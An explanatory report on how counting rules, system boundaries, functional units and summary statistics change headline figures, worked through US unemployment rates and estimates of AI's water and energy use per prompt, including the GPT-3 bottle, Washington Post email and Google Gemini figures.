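# How accounting choices change headline figures for AI's harms and capabilities

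## Why one quantity can have several correct values

A headline figure is the single number people quote for a result, such as a country's unemployment rate. Most headline figures depend on decisions about what to count. Where reasonable people could decide differently, the same facts give several values, each correct under its own rule. Many of the best-known figures about artificial intelligence are of this kind, including those for AI systems' water and energy use, training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into building a system) and test scores. The unemployment rate is a useful example because the US government publishes several versions of it every month, along with the counts anyone can use to recalculate them.

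### The US unemployment rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives an official US unemployment rate of 4.1 percent for October 2026 and a broader rate of 7.9 percent. Both come from the same questions to the same sample of about 60,000 households.

The Bureau's official unemployment rate, U-3, is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. The Bureau counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had actively looked for it in the preceding four weeks. People on temporary layoff need not have looked. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed.

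The broader rate, U-6, adds two groups. The first is people "marginally attached" to the labour force, who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. The second is people who work part time only because they cannot get full-time hours. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) gives the example of a shop worker who would like to be full time but whose store is too quiet to offer the hours. The Bureau adds both groups to the top of the fraction, but only the marginally attached to the bottom, because the part-timers are already counted in the labour force.

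| Measure, October 2026 | People counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1: jobless for 15 weeks or longer | 3,205,000 | 170,683,000 | 1.9% |
| U-3: all unemployed (official rate) | 7,068,000 | 170,683,000 | 4.1% |
| U-5: U-3 plus the marginally attached | 8,707,000 | 172,322,000 | 5.1% |
| U-6: U-5 plus involuntary part-timers | 13,547,000 | 172,322,000 | 7.9% |

Involuntary part-timers account for about 2.8 of the 3.7 percentage points between the official rate and the broad one, and the marginally attached account for the rest. The choice of rate also affects the trend. In *The Employment Situation* (2026) for November, the Bureau put the official rate at 4.0 percent, down a tenth of a point from October. The same release reports 384,000 fewer involuntary part-timers than in October, and its partly rounded counts give a U-6 of about 7.5 percent, down roughly four tenths of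 a point.

The Bureau has kept the official definition nearly unchanged since 1940. It added a range of alternative measures in the 1970s because, according to *Measures of labor underutilization from the Current Population Survey*, not everyone was satisfied with the official figures. It introduced the current set of six in 1995, after redesigning the survey.

### Choices, errors and false statements

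An accounting choice is a decision about what to count, what to divide it by, and how to summarise the result. People can make it before or after measuring. Leaving involuntary part-timers out of U-3 and including them in U-6 are both accounting choices.

Measurement error is the gap between the number a rule produced in practice and the number it would have produced with perfect information, and more data tend to shrink it. For example, the Bureau first estimated the change in payroll jobs for September 2026 at +29,000, then revised it to +60,000 a month later and +3,000 a month after that, as late reports came in from employers and it recalculated its seasonal adjustments. The definition of a payroll job stayed the same throughout. U-3 and U-6, by contrast, have different definitions, so they would still be several points apart even if the Bureau questioned every household in the country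 without a mistake.

A reported number is false when it does not follow from the rule its author claims to have used. An official who had October's counts and announced a U-3 unemployment rate of 3.5 percent would be reporting a false number, whether carelessly or on purpose.

An accounting choice can reverse the sign of a figure as well as change its size. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, gives an example. The published US labour force was 171,541,000 in November 2025 and 170,505,000 a year later, and some commentators concluded that it had shrunk by a million. But each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months, so the series jumps. The Bureau also has an experimental series that applies the new estimates to past months, and on that series the labour force grew by 337,000 over the same year. Berger thinks the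 second answer is much better, since the older published levels are known to be off, though the next population estimates may change it again.

### Five choices that recur

The simplest choice is what to count. A library that lent 10,000 printed books and 30,000 e-books last year lent either 10,000 books or 40,000, depending on whether e-books count. The US unemployment measures U-3 and U-6 differ largely for the same reason. U-6 includes a shop assistant who works 25 hours a week and wants 40 in the same total as people with no job, while U-3 does not.

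The system boundary is the line between what a figure includes and what it leaves out. Drawing it usually means deciding how far to follow a supply chain. If a bakery's ovens burn 100 units of gas a day, and the mill and vans that serve it burn another 150, its bread takes 100 or 250 units a day, depending on where the boundary is drawn. Job counts also have boundaries. The Bureau's payroll survey excludes farm workers, people working in private households and most of the self-employed, while the household survey includes them all. In November the payroll survey showed a loss of 6,000 jobs and the household survey showed a gain of 22,000 people in work. The different boundaries may have contributed to this gap, but it could equally be noise, because the Bureau considers a monthly change statistically significant only at about 122,000 in the payroll survey and 650,000 in the household survey.

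The functional unit is the "per what" of a figure. A bus that burns 40 litres of fuel over 100 kilometres with 20 people aboard uses 40 litres per vehicle or 2 litres per passenger. Similarly, dividing October's unemployed by the labour force gives a rate of 4.1 percent, while dividing the same number by all civilians aged 16 and over (outside institutions such as prisons) gives 2.6 percent.

Allocation is the rule that divides a shared cost among the things that share it. If two tenants rent a flat for £900 a month and one bedroom is twice the size of the other, the smaller room costs £450 under an equal split and £300 under a split by bedroom size. Both splits cover the full rent. Measuring the rooms more carefully does not help the tenants choose between the splits, because they can agree on the exact sizes and still disagree about whether size should matter.

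The last choice is the summary statistic, a single number that represents many. If nine patients wait 10 minutes each and a tenth waits five hours, the mean wait is 39 minutes, but the median, the middle value when the waits are ranked by length, is 10 minutes. The Bureau publishes both for spells of unemployment. In October, unemployed people had been out of work for a mean of 27.1 weeks and a median of 11.9 weeks. The mean was higher because a minority of very long spells pulled it up.

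The median length of unemployment can also mislead, because it can rise while the job market improves. It reached 12.2 weeks in November, a five-year high, and Berger saw people share the number as bad news. But nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment had been among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, and the median rose because fewer of them were left in the count.

### How honest figures come to differ tenfold

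Selective framing means choosing whichever of several defensible counts suits the speaker. A government that quotes 4.1 percent and an opposition that quotes 7.9 percent both repeat the Bureau's numbers accurately. It is hard to tell from a single quotation whether either chose its rate for effect. The evidence usually comes from a pattern, such as the two parties switching rates after an election, or a company measuring itself by one rule and its competitor by another.

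Mixing counting rules within one comparison can make it false, not just differently framed, even when both figures are correct. Setting the U-6 rate of 7.9 percent for October 2026 beside the official unemployment rate of 4.5 percent for November 2025 would show a surge in unemployment that never took place, because U-6 also counts people the official rate leaves out.

Two figures can differ widely without anyone trying to skew them, because the effects of accounting choices multiply. Suppose that a parcel company's vans burn 1,000 litres of fuel a week to deliver 10,000 parcels, that those parcels make up 5,000 customer orders, and that the company's lorries and warehouses burn another 1,500 litres. The engineer who plans the van routes wants to know about an ordinary delivery, so she counts only van fuel and takes the median parcel, which uses 0.05 litres. (The mean is 0.1, because a few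 remote addresses use a lot of fuel.) A climate campaigner wants to know the climate impact of an online purchase, so he divides all 2,500 litres by 5,000 orders and gets 0.5 litres. The boundary (which fuel is counted) contributes a factor of 2.5, the functional unit (parcel or order) a factor of 2, and the summary statistic (median or mean) another factor of 2, so his figure is ten times hers. Both figures are correct, and each is a sensible answer to the question behind it.

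Unemployment figures vary even more. The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, an economic research organisation, publishes a rate of "functional unemployment" that also counts people with too few hours or too little pay. *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed* (The Intellectualist, 2026) gives the latest figure as 23.5 percent of the labour force. That is about twelve times October's U-1 rate of 1.9 percent, which counts only people who had been jobless for 15 weeks or longer. Economists have good reason to use U-1 to study long spells without work, and something like the institute's measure to estimate how many people cannot make a living.

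A correct figure can become a false statement if its label loses a qualifying word. The CBS News headline *Nearly 25% of U.S. workers are "functionally unemployed," economic analysis finds* includes the word "functionally". Without it, most readers would take the number for the ordinary unemployment rate.

### Why some figures come under more pressure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

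A firm with 38 full-time and 20 half-time employees has 58 employees by headcount and 48 by full-time equivalents. It matters little which count a researcher studying firm size uses, as long as she treats every firm alike, and a colleague who dislikes her rule can redo the sum with another. But if a law requires a costly safety audit for firms with 50 or more employees and does not define "employee", the choice of count determines whether the firm must pay for the audit, and the firm is probably the one doing the counting. Even if the law specifies full-time equivalents, the firm has a reason to stay just under 50, perhaps by cutting hours or using contractors, which makes the number of employees a poorer guide to the firm's real size.

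A figure used to sell a product is open to the same treatment. The seller picks the rule, the buyer sees only the result, and a rival with a less flattering number has good reason to look for a more favorable rule. Researchers can do this too, since a startling number brings attention, but their readers more often have the means and motive to check. One protection is the Bureau's practice of fixing its definitions before the data come in and printing all six rates in one table, so anyone can see what a speaker who quotes only one has left out.

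### Training, inference and FLOP

The first thing to settle about a figure for an AI model is whether it covers making the model or using it. The kind of model behind a chatbot is essentially an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Computers repeatedly run the formula on large amounts of text, compare its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the guess. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, and the parameters normally stay fixed during it.

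Training is a one-time cost, whereas inference adds a cost with every request. The training cost per request therefore depends on how many requests one assumes the model will answer. A training cost of 100 units comes to 0.1 per request if the model answers 1,000 requests in its lifetime and 0.001 if it answers 100,000.

Developers and regulators often express the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Training runs use so many FLOP that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The similar abbreviations FLOPS and FLOP/s refer to speed, in operations per second. If 1,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, the total is 10^3 × 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^24 FLOP.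 A hundred such chips would need about four months to reach the same total.

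## Water withdrawn and water consumed

The chips that run AI models turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. Many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water, and most of the power plants that supply them also use water for cooling. Estimates of AI's water use therefore depend on whether they include water that is returned to its source and water used by the power plants. Together, these two choices can change the result almost a hundredfold.

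### Two meanings of "water use"

Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, including what later goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not return to the local source, mostly because it evaporates. People who publish figures for data centres often call either one "water use". In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a Pacific Institute brief, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) urge readers to check which one a figure measures before comparing it with another.

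A cooling tower both withdraws and consumes water. Pumps carry warm water to the top of the tower and spray it into moving air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest for reuse. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator has to drain the loop after a few rounds and refill it with fresh water. Withdrawal is all the water the operator adds, and consumption is only the part that evaporates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that about 80 percent of the withdrawal evaporates when water quality is good. Cooley and Shimabuku found a median of 74 percent across 36 facilities that report both quantities, with a range from 10 to 94 percent.

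Power plants evaporate a much smaller share of the water they withdraw. Some pass river water through the plant once and return nearly all of it, slightly warmer. On average, the US power sector withdraws 11.6 gallons per kilowatt-hour and consumes 1.2, so about nine-tenths of the water goes back, according to figures in *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, a post on the OECD's AI site. (A kilowatt-hour, or kWh, is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.)

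Consumption is the better measure of long-term scarcity in a river basin, because farms and towns downstream cannot use water that has evaporated. Withdrawal is the better measure of demand on a town's water system, because the utility must treat and pump every litre a customer draws, including litres that return as wastewater. Utilities must build for the hottest day of the year, so peak daily withdrawal matters most to them.

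### The formula and four answers for one kilowatt-hour

Direct water is water used at the data centre itself, and indirect water is water used to generate its electricity. Two ratios connect them to the energy that the servers use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE), which has an international standard behind it, is the litres of water a data centre consumes on site for each kWh used by its computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.17 means that cooling, fans and electrical losses take another 0.17 kWh for every kWh of computing. Li and colleagues combine the two as follows:

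water per kWh of server energy = WUE + PUE × water per kWh of electricity

PUE multiplies the electricity term because the power plant has to supply the cooling equipment as well as the servers. It does not multiply WUE, which is already measured per kWh of server energy. Replacing both water factors with their withdrawal equivalents gives the water withdrawn.

For the United States, Li and colleagues use a PUE of 1.17 and a WUE of 0.55, both Microsoft averages, and estimate that each kWh of electricity takes 3.142 litres of water consumed or 43.8 litres withdrawn. These figures don't include direct withdrawal, but Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that US data centres evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, so 0.55 litres consumed implies about 0.73 litres withdrawn.

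| Water for 1 kWh of server energy | Consumed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0.55 litres | 0.55 ÷ 0.75 = 0.73 litres |
| Direct plus indirect | 0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142 = 4.2 litres | 0.73 + 1.17 × 43.8 = 52 litres |

The largest figure is about 95 times the smallest. Switching from consumption to withdrawal adds a third to the direct figure but multiplies the combined figure by twelve, because indirect use includes nearly all the water that power plants withdraw and return. A speaker could honestly describe either direct consumption or total withdrawal as the water used, depending on whether they want a small or a large number.

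The factors are less certain than they look in the table. For electricity, Li and colleagues mention a newer US estimate of 4.35 litres consumed per kWh, which would raise combined consumption from 4.2 to 5.6 litres. For WUE, Cooley and Shimabuku give a modelled US average of 0.36 and a figure of about 1.8 for data centres built for AI. This fivefold difference raises combined consumption only from 4.0 to 5.5 litres because power plants account for most of it.

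Hydropower causes most of the variation between places. Reservoirs behind dams lose water to evaporation, and many analysts attribute that loss to the electricity. Li and colleagues put water consumption at 9.5 litres per kWh in Washington State, which relies on dams, and 1.3 litres in Texas. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a US technology think tank, gives a similar contrast, with 2.1 gallons per kWh in the Pacific Northwest and 0.13 in California. Critics object that the reservoirs would lose the same water whether or not a data centre bought the power. The usual convention, which Li and colleagues describe, is also inconsistent. Analysts count reservoir evaporation as consumption but leave hydropower out of withdrawal, so a grid that relies on dams can be recorded as consuming water it never withdrew.

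A low WUE does not guarantee a low total either. A planned Microsoft site in India has a projected WUE of zero, but the formula still gives 4.9 litres per kWh, compared with the US average of 4.2. Most of the difference comes from the site's projected PUE of 1.43, which means it needs more electricity for each kWh of computing. The water consumed per kWh of electricity is only about 10 percent higher than in the US.

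### GPT-3 and ten to fifty responses per bottle

Much of the public argument about AI's water use goes back to a study in which Li and colleagues estimated the water consumption of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded the models behind ChatGPT. The study's corresponding author was Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside.

"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" uses an outside estimate of 1,287,000 kWh for training GPT-3. Multiplying by the WUE of 0.55 gives about 700,000 litres evaporated on site. Power plants add 1,287,000 × 1.17 × 3.142, or about 4.7 million litres, for a total of 5.4 million. People quote both figures as the water used to train GPT-3, and each is correct for its own system boundary. At a withdrawal rate of 52 litres per kWh, the same run withdrew about 67 million litres.

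OpenAI has not said where it trained the model, so the team repeated the calculation for Microsoft's data centre locations. The total ranged from 2.3 million litres in Ireland to 15.3 million in Washington State. Location is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than most of the other inputs.

To estimate the water footprint of using GPT-3, Li and colleagues assumed that a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output takes 0.004 kWh, based on the developers' estimate of about 0.4 kWh for 100 pages of text. At 4.2 litres per kWh, that comes to 16.9 millilitres, of which 2.2 evaporate at the data centre. A 500 ml bottle covers about 30 responses at the US average, 10 in Washington State and 70 in Ireland. The team summarised this as a bottle for "roughly 10-50 medium-length responses".

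Li and colleagues considered this estimate conservative. The later journal version of *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* cites measurements of Falcon-180B, an open model of about GPT-3's size, which used around 0.016 kWh per request. That is four times the energy assumed in the estimate, so water use would also quadruple, to about 68 ml per response, and a bottle would cover only seven responses.

### From thirty responses to one email

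In September 2024 the Washington Post published Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, reported with help from Ren's group. It estimated that GPT-4, a larger successor to GPT-3, consumed 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email, as Crouse (2024) reported two days later in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle of Water*. Eighteen months earlier, about the same amount of water was estimated to cover about thirty responses, each longer than 100 words.

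The water factors barely changed between the two figures. Andy Masley writes in *I might have found the specific way...* that the Post assumed 140 watt-hours (0.14 kWh) per email. Dividing 519 ml by 0.14 kWh gives 3.7 litres per kWh, the sum of WUE and the electricity factor if the 140 watt-hours already include the data centre's overhead. The energy, however, rose from 4 watt-hours to 140, a factor of 35.

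Masley, an independent researcher who has written at length against alarm over AI's water use, tried to reconstruct the 140 watt-hour figure. Ren had said on a podcast that he extrapolated from small open models to GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters. By Masley's reading of Ren's work, an email from Llama-3-70B takes about 5 watt-hours. GPT-4's rumoured size is about 26 times Llama's 70 billion parameters, and multiplying by 26 gives roughly 133 watt-hours. But the leaks that gave the 1.8 trillion figure also described GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each word. Masley counts about 280 billion active parameters, four times Llama's. He adds that the laboratory measurements behind the Llama figure probably overstate the energy use of a commercial service by a factor of 4 to 20. After smaller corrections, he concludes that the 140 watt-hour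 figure was 50 to 250 times too high.

Ren gives a different source for the number. He told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy estimate was a mid-2024 figure from EcoLogits, an organisation that estimates the energy use of AI services. Masley's individual correction factors are therefore guesses about a method he could not see. His simplest check does not depend on them, and it makes 140 watt-hours implausible whatever the source. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so using 140 watt-hours on one short email would occupy a whole server for 50 seconds, but such servers handle many requests at once.

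The figure also lost its qualifiers as it spread. Fortune (2024) repeated that ChatGPT "consumes 519 milliliters" for a 100-word email. Crouse's headline referred to ChatGPT in general, without naming the model. Tom's Hardware's headline used "up to 3 bottles", from the same research's estimate of 1,408 ml for Washington State. The estimate for Texas was 235 ml. Social media posts applied the email figure to any prompt. Many readers also assumed that the data centre consumed all of the water, although power plants account for about 85 percent of it.

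Ren told Sentient that the bottle figure was "time-specific, assumption-based" and that nobody should apply it to ChatGPT in general or to today's optimised systems. EcoLogits's current figure for an email from ChatGPT 5.5 is 6.1 ml, and Ren attributes the difference to changes in method and newer data. In July 2026 Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that current models use perhaps thirty times less water per prompt than the bottle. That would be about 17 ml, almost exactly the 2023 estimate for GPT-3. Developers' own figures also differ widely. Google reports 0.26 ml for a Gemini prompt, and the French company Mistral reports 45 ml for a page of text.

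### When withdrawal passes for consumption

Li and colleagues also projected AI's worldwide water use for 2027. They used an outside forecast of 85 to 134 billion kWh of electricity to estimate a withdrawal of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, direct and indirect together. They put consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, one-eleventh as much, but the paper's abstract gives only the withdrawal figure.

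"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" compares AI's projected water withdrawal in 2027, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, with the yearly withdrawal of four to six Denmarks, or half that of the United Kingdom. The comparison is sound because both figures measure withdrawal. Comparing AI's withdrawal with a country's consumption would overstate AI's share about elevenfold, which is an easy mistake to make because "use" can mean either.

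Ceres, a US sustainability group, estimated in August 2026 that generating power for data centres in seven states uses about 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water a year. Bloomberg Law's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026) converted this to 10.4 million acre-feet and compared it with California's urban water demand of about 8 million. The summary line of Amir (2026), *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, then said that the data centres "consume" that volume.

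The 3.4 trillion gallons cannot be consumption. At 1.2 gallons per kWh, consuming that much would take about 2,800 billion kWh, and all US data centres together used 177 to 192 billion kWh in 2024, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026). The figure makes more sense as withdrawal, and one of the Ceres report's co-authors, quoted by Trellis, spoke of "freshwater withdrawals". It is high even for withdrawal. At the national average of 11.6 gallons per kWh, it implies about 290 billion kWh in seven states, so either their plants withdraw unusually large amounts or the Ceres model assumes a much larger load. In any case, the comparison with California is between water that mostly flows back into rivers and the supply that cities need.

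Sceptics have also confused the two measures. Masley published a chart of water consumption by industry and later noted that his source for steel had probably mistaken withdrawals for consumption, which made data centres look smaller by comparison.

### National and global totals

With the scopes written out, the main estimates are easier to compare.

| Estimate | What it covers | Billion litres a year |
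|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for 2023 | All US data centres, direct consumption | 66 |
| Same | Indirect consumption | 800 |
| Guidi and Dominici | 472 large US data centres, direct consumption | 74 |
| Same | Indirect consumption | 226 |
| Same, without reservoir evaporation | Indirect consumption | 128 |
| Han and colleagues, for 2030 | All US data centres, direct consumption | 230–420 |
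| Same | Direct withdrawal | 300–570 |
| Li and colleagues, for 2027 | AI worldwide, direct and indirect consumption | 380–600 |
| Same | Direct and indirect withdrawal | 4,200–6,600 |

*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) maps 472 hyperscale, or very large, sites and estimates that they use about 300 billion litres of water a year, three quarters of it through electricity generation. Different assumptions about efficiency and load give totals between 205 and 451 billion litres. Without reservoir evaporation, which the paper attributes to hydropower at 8 litres per kWh, the 300 billion total falls to 202 billion.

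The Berkeley total, as ITIF reports it, is nearly three times as large, partly because it covers every US data centre and not only the largest. The rest of the gap comes from the water attributed to electricity. Guidi and Dominici's indirect total works out at 1.9 litres per kWh, less than half the 4.35 litres in the Berkeley estimate. Their direct estimate is higher, however, with 472 sites consuming more water on site than the Berkeley figure for all US data centres in 2023. Growth since then may explain this, but Guidi and Dominici also lacked measurements and assumed the same WUE for every site. They note that Google, Microsoft and Meta together reported about 25 billion litres of direct consumption, which they consider broadly consistent with their estimate once scaled up to their whole sample.

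Differences of this size are normal. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) reviewed 31 studies and found, for a US case, that their design choices alone could change the estimate about 24-fold. He also found that many of the studies do not state their hydropower assumptions clearly or use terms consistently. Company data do little to resolve the uncertainty about indirect consumption, because few companies publish it. Meta is the only one of the largest operators that does, according to Latitude Media, and in 2024 its indirect consumption was more than 20 times its direct consumption. Cooley and Shimabuku report that this ratio ranges from 2.4 to 12 across published studies.

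The choice between withdrawal and consumption also changes data centres' share of water use. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 US data centres could account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water that public systems withdraw, but 4 to 7 percent of the water that those systems' customers consume. Both ranges describe the same water use, and they differ because data centres evaporate about 75 percent of the water they draw, while other customers of public systems evaporate about 12 percent and send the rest down the drain to treatment.

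### What a town's pipes can carry

Even a careful yearly total doesn't show whether a town's water system can serve a new data centre, because data centres draw the most water on the hottest days, when households do too. Han and colleagues find that the peaking factor for data centres, the ratio of highest to average daily use, often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10. The median facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample of 65 withdraws an average of 121,000 gallons a day over the year. With a peaking factor of 6 to 10, it would need 0.7 to 1.2 million gallons on its peak day, and the utility has to build enough capacity to supply that.

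WUE doesn't show peak demand, because it is normally a yearly average. A data centre that evaporates water on only a few dozen days a year can have an excellent WUE and still need a large pipe. Han and colleagues cite planned sites that may need as much as 8 million gallons on a peak day.

They estimate that, if the water intensity of 2024 persists, US data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030. New York City's average daily supply is about 1,000 million gallons. If the industry cuts its water intensity by 10 percent every year, data centres will need 227 to 604 million gallons a day instead. They value the new capacity at around $10 billion, and at up to $58 billion in the worst case. These costs are small compared with what the industry spends on AI, but they fall on particular towns, which cannot use spare capacity from distant parts of the country.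 One Indiana project to add 25 million gallons a day, partly for a Meta data centre, will take about six years.

Akinade and colleagues turned this into an index for single facilities, which divides the water a data centre evaporates on its peak day by the most its local utility can deliver in a day. Across ten US sites, peak-day evaporation ranges from 0.2 to 134 percent of what the utility can deliver. The differences come from the facility's size relative to the utility, the fraction of its water that evaporates, and how sharply its demand peaks.

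The index counts only evaporated water, which understates how much a data centre draws from the utility. If three quarters of the water a data centre draws evaporates, a score of 75 percent means that it would draw everything the utility can deliver. Still, the index measures local demand, which global estimates cannot. Alex de Vries-Gao's estimate, for example, stays at the level of company totals, as Akinade and colleagues point out, and such totals don't show which towns have to supply the water.

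### Golf courses and hamburgers

Masley argues that AI's water use is not a serious national issue. By his figures, US data centres consumed about 50 million gallons a day on site in 2023, which was 0.04 percent of the country's freshwater consumption and 3 percent of what its golf industry consumes. About a fifth of data-centre activity was AI, so AI's share was smaller. Including the water consumed by the power plants that supply them, he estimates that all data centres account for 0.2 percent of freshwater consumption.

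That last number looks too low. The Berkeley estimate for electricity alone is about 580 million gallons a day, and adding the water used on site brings the share to nearly 0.5 percent. Counting both would also raise data centres from 3 percent of golf's consumption to roughly a third. The 3 percent is the fairer comparison if golf's figure covers only irrigation, as it seems to, because both figures then leave out the water used to generate electricity. But it doesn't measure AI's total footprint. This doesn't overturn Masley's main point, because half a percent is still a modest share for an industry that carries the whole internet.

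The hamburger comparison works for individuals but not for whole industries. Sentient reports that a kilogram of beef takes 925 litres of water, not counting rain. A quarter-pound patty therefore takes about 105 litres, as much as 6,200 GPT-3 responses at 16.9 ml each, or 200 emails at the discredited figure of 519 ml. The beef figure includes water used to grow feed, so it should be compared with the 16.9 ml total, which includes water used by power plants, rather than the 2.2 ml that evaporates at the data centre. Counting rain would make beef look far worse, because most of farming's water is rain held in the soil, while most of AI's comes from rivers, lakes and groundwater. For someone deciding whether to feel guilty about using a chatbot, the comparison holds up under any of these choices.

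Comparing data centres with beef by their shares of national water consumption does not help a town decide whether to approve a data centre, because national shares hide local water stress. Beef production uses water on many farms over months, much of it untreated, whereas a data centre draws mainly from a single utility and most heavily on the hottest days. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centres' water and that two-thirds of new construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress.

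Masley also looked for places where data centres had raised water bills or harmed supply through normal operation, and found one partial case, Newton County in Georgia. He argues that elsewhere, a large, steady customer helps a utility pay for its pipes, and that operators have often funded upgrades themselves. Han and colleagues' examples partly support his argument. In one, a company committed up to $400 million to public water systems in Louisiana.

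However, his evidence covers data centres already running, while Han and colleagues are worried about future ones. They also point out that when a utility has no water to spare, the operator may switch to dry cooling, which needs no water on site but more electricity in summer. The statistics then show the unmet demand for water as zero, so a search for harmed towns will miss it.

Both sides can be right, as in Newton County. Masley estimates that the existing Meta data centre uses about 2 percent of the county's water. According to the post on the OECD's site, companies have since filed nine applications for new data centres there, and some of the companies asked for more water per day than the whole county uses during a summer heatwave.

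## The footprint of one Gemini prompt

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, consumed 0.26 millilitres of water and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions in May of that year. Most earlier figures for commercial chatbots came from outsiders who had to guess at the machines and the traffic. Google had much less to guess because it had power readings from its own servers and a count of its own prompts. Its results still depend on accounting choices, but it gave enough detail for readers to redo much of the arithmetic under other rules.

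### From 0.10 to 0.24 watt-hours

Over periods of at least a day, Google metered the machines that serve Gemini and divided the energy of each component by the number of prompts.

| Component | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines that stand ready for surges and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
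| Data-centre overhead, such as cooling | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

Google also gave a much lower figure, 0.10 Wh, to show what a narrower method would have produced. In the company's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) attribute this figure to counting active chips alone. That explains only part of the difference, because active chips use 0.14 Wh per prompt across all of Google's data centres. Google reached 0.10 Wh by also limiting the sample to the most efficient tenth of its data centres, which imitates a laboratory test on a fully busy machine. It published the other components for those sites too, so readers can compare active chips alone with all components for either group of data centres.

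| Wh per prompt | Accelerators only | All four components |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All data centres | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The system boundary contributes a factor of 1.7 and the choice of sites a factor of 1.4. Vahdat and Dean argue that the narrow count measures "theoretical efficiency" and substantially understates what the service uses. They are right about energy, because an accelerator cannot answer a prompt without a host machine, and the idle machines are there so that users still get a reply during a surge.

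Most published estimates were higher than Google's, even though many had narrower boundaries. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, offers an explanation. It models large language models under commercial conditions, where a server handles many requests at once, and finds a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It concludes that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed lightly loaded machines. A narrow boundary lowers an estimate, but a lightly loaded test server raises it, usually by more. This estimate from a competitor is close to Google's 0.24 Wh, which is a reason to believe Google's number for ordinary prompts.

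### Five drops of water

Google derived its water figure from the energy figure. Its data centres have a WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh, which is the same as 1.15 ml per Wh. WUE applies to the computing equipment only, so the overhead comes off first:

(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 ml per Wh = 0.25 ml

The published 0.26 differs only because Google rounded the energy to two decimals before printing it. The narrow count works the same way, with 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.115, or 0.12 ml. (One passage of Google's paper has 0.15 ml instead, which the formula does not support.)

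This figure counts only direct water consumption. Generating the same 0.24 Wh consumes another 0.75 ml at power plants, using the US average of 3.142 litres per kWh. That brings the total to about 1.0 ml, or 1.3 ml with the newer estimate of 4.35 litres per kWh. Google consumes about 80 percent of the water it withdraws, so it withdraws 0.33 ml per prompt on site, and at the US average the power plants withdraw another 10.5 ml. US averages fit Google's data centres only roughly, because they are spread around the world. Depending on which water is counted, the figure for one prompt ranges from 0.12 to 11 ml.

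Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, in The Verge, reports that outside experts mainly criticized the study for leaving out the water used by power plants. "They're just hiding the critical information," said Shaolei Ren, whose team produced the bottle estimate for GPT-3. Alex de Vries-Gao called the figure the tip of the iceberg. Ren objected in particular to the paper's description of 0.26 ml as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of up to 50 ml. The 50 ml figure came from Ren's own research and included water for electricity.

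The gap shrinks a great deal when both estimates count only on-site water consumption. Ren's team put this at 2.2 ml for a GPT-3 response at the US average, about eight times Google's figure, whereas 50 ml is about 190 times. The remaining eightfold gap comes from energy. The team assumed 4 Wh per response, about 18 times the 0.22 Wh that Google's computing equipment uses per prompt, but Google's higher WUE (1.15 against 0.55) roughly halves the resulting gap in water use.

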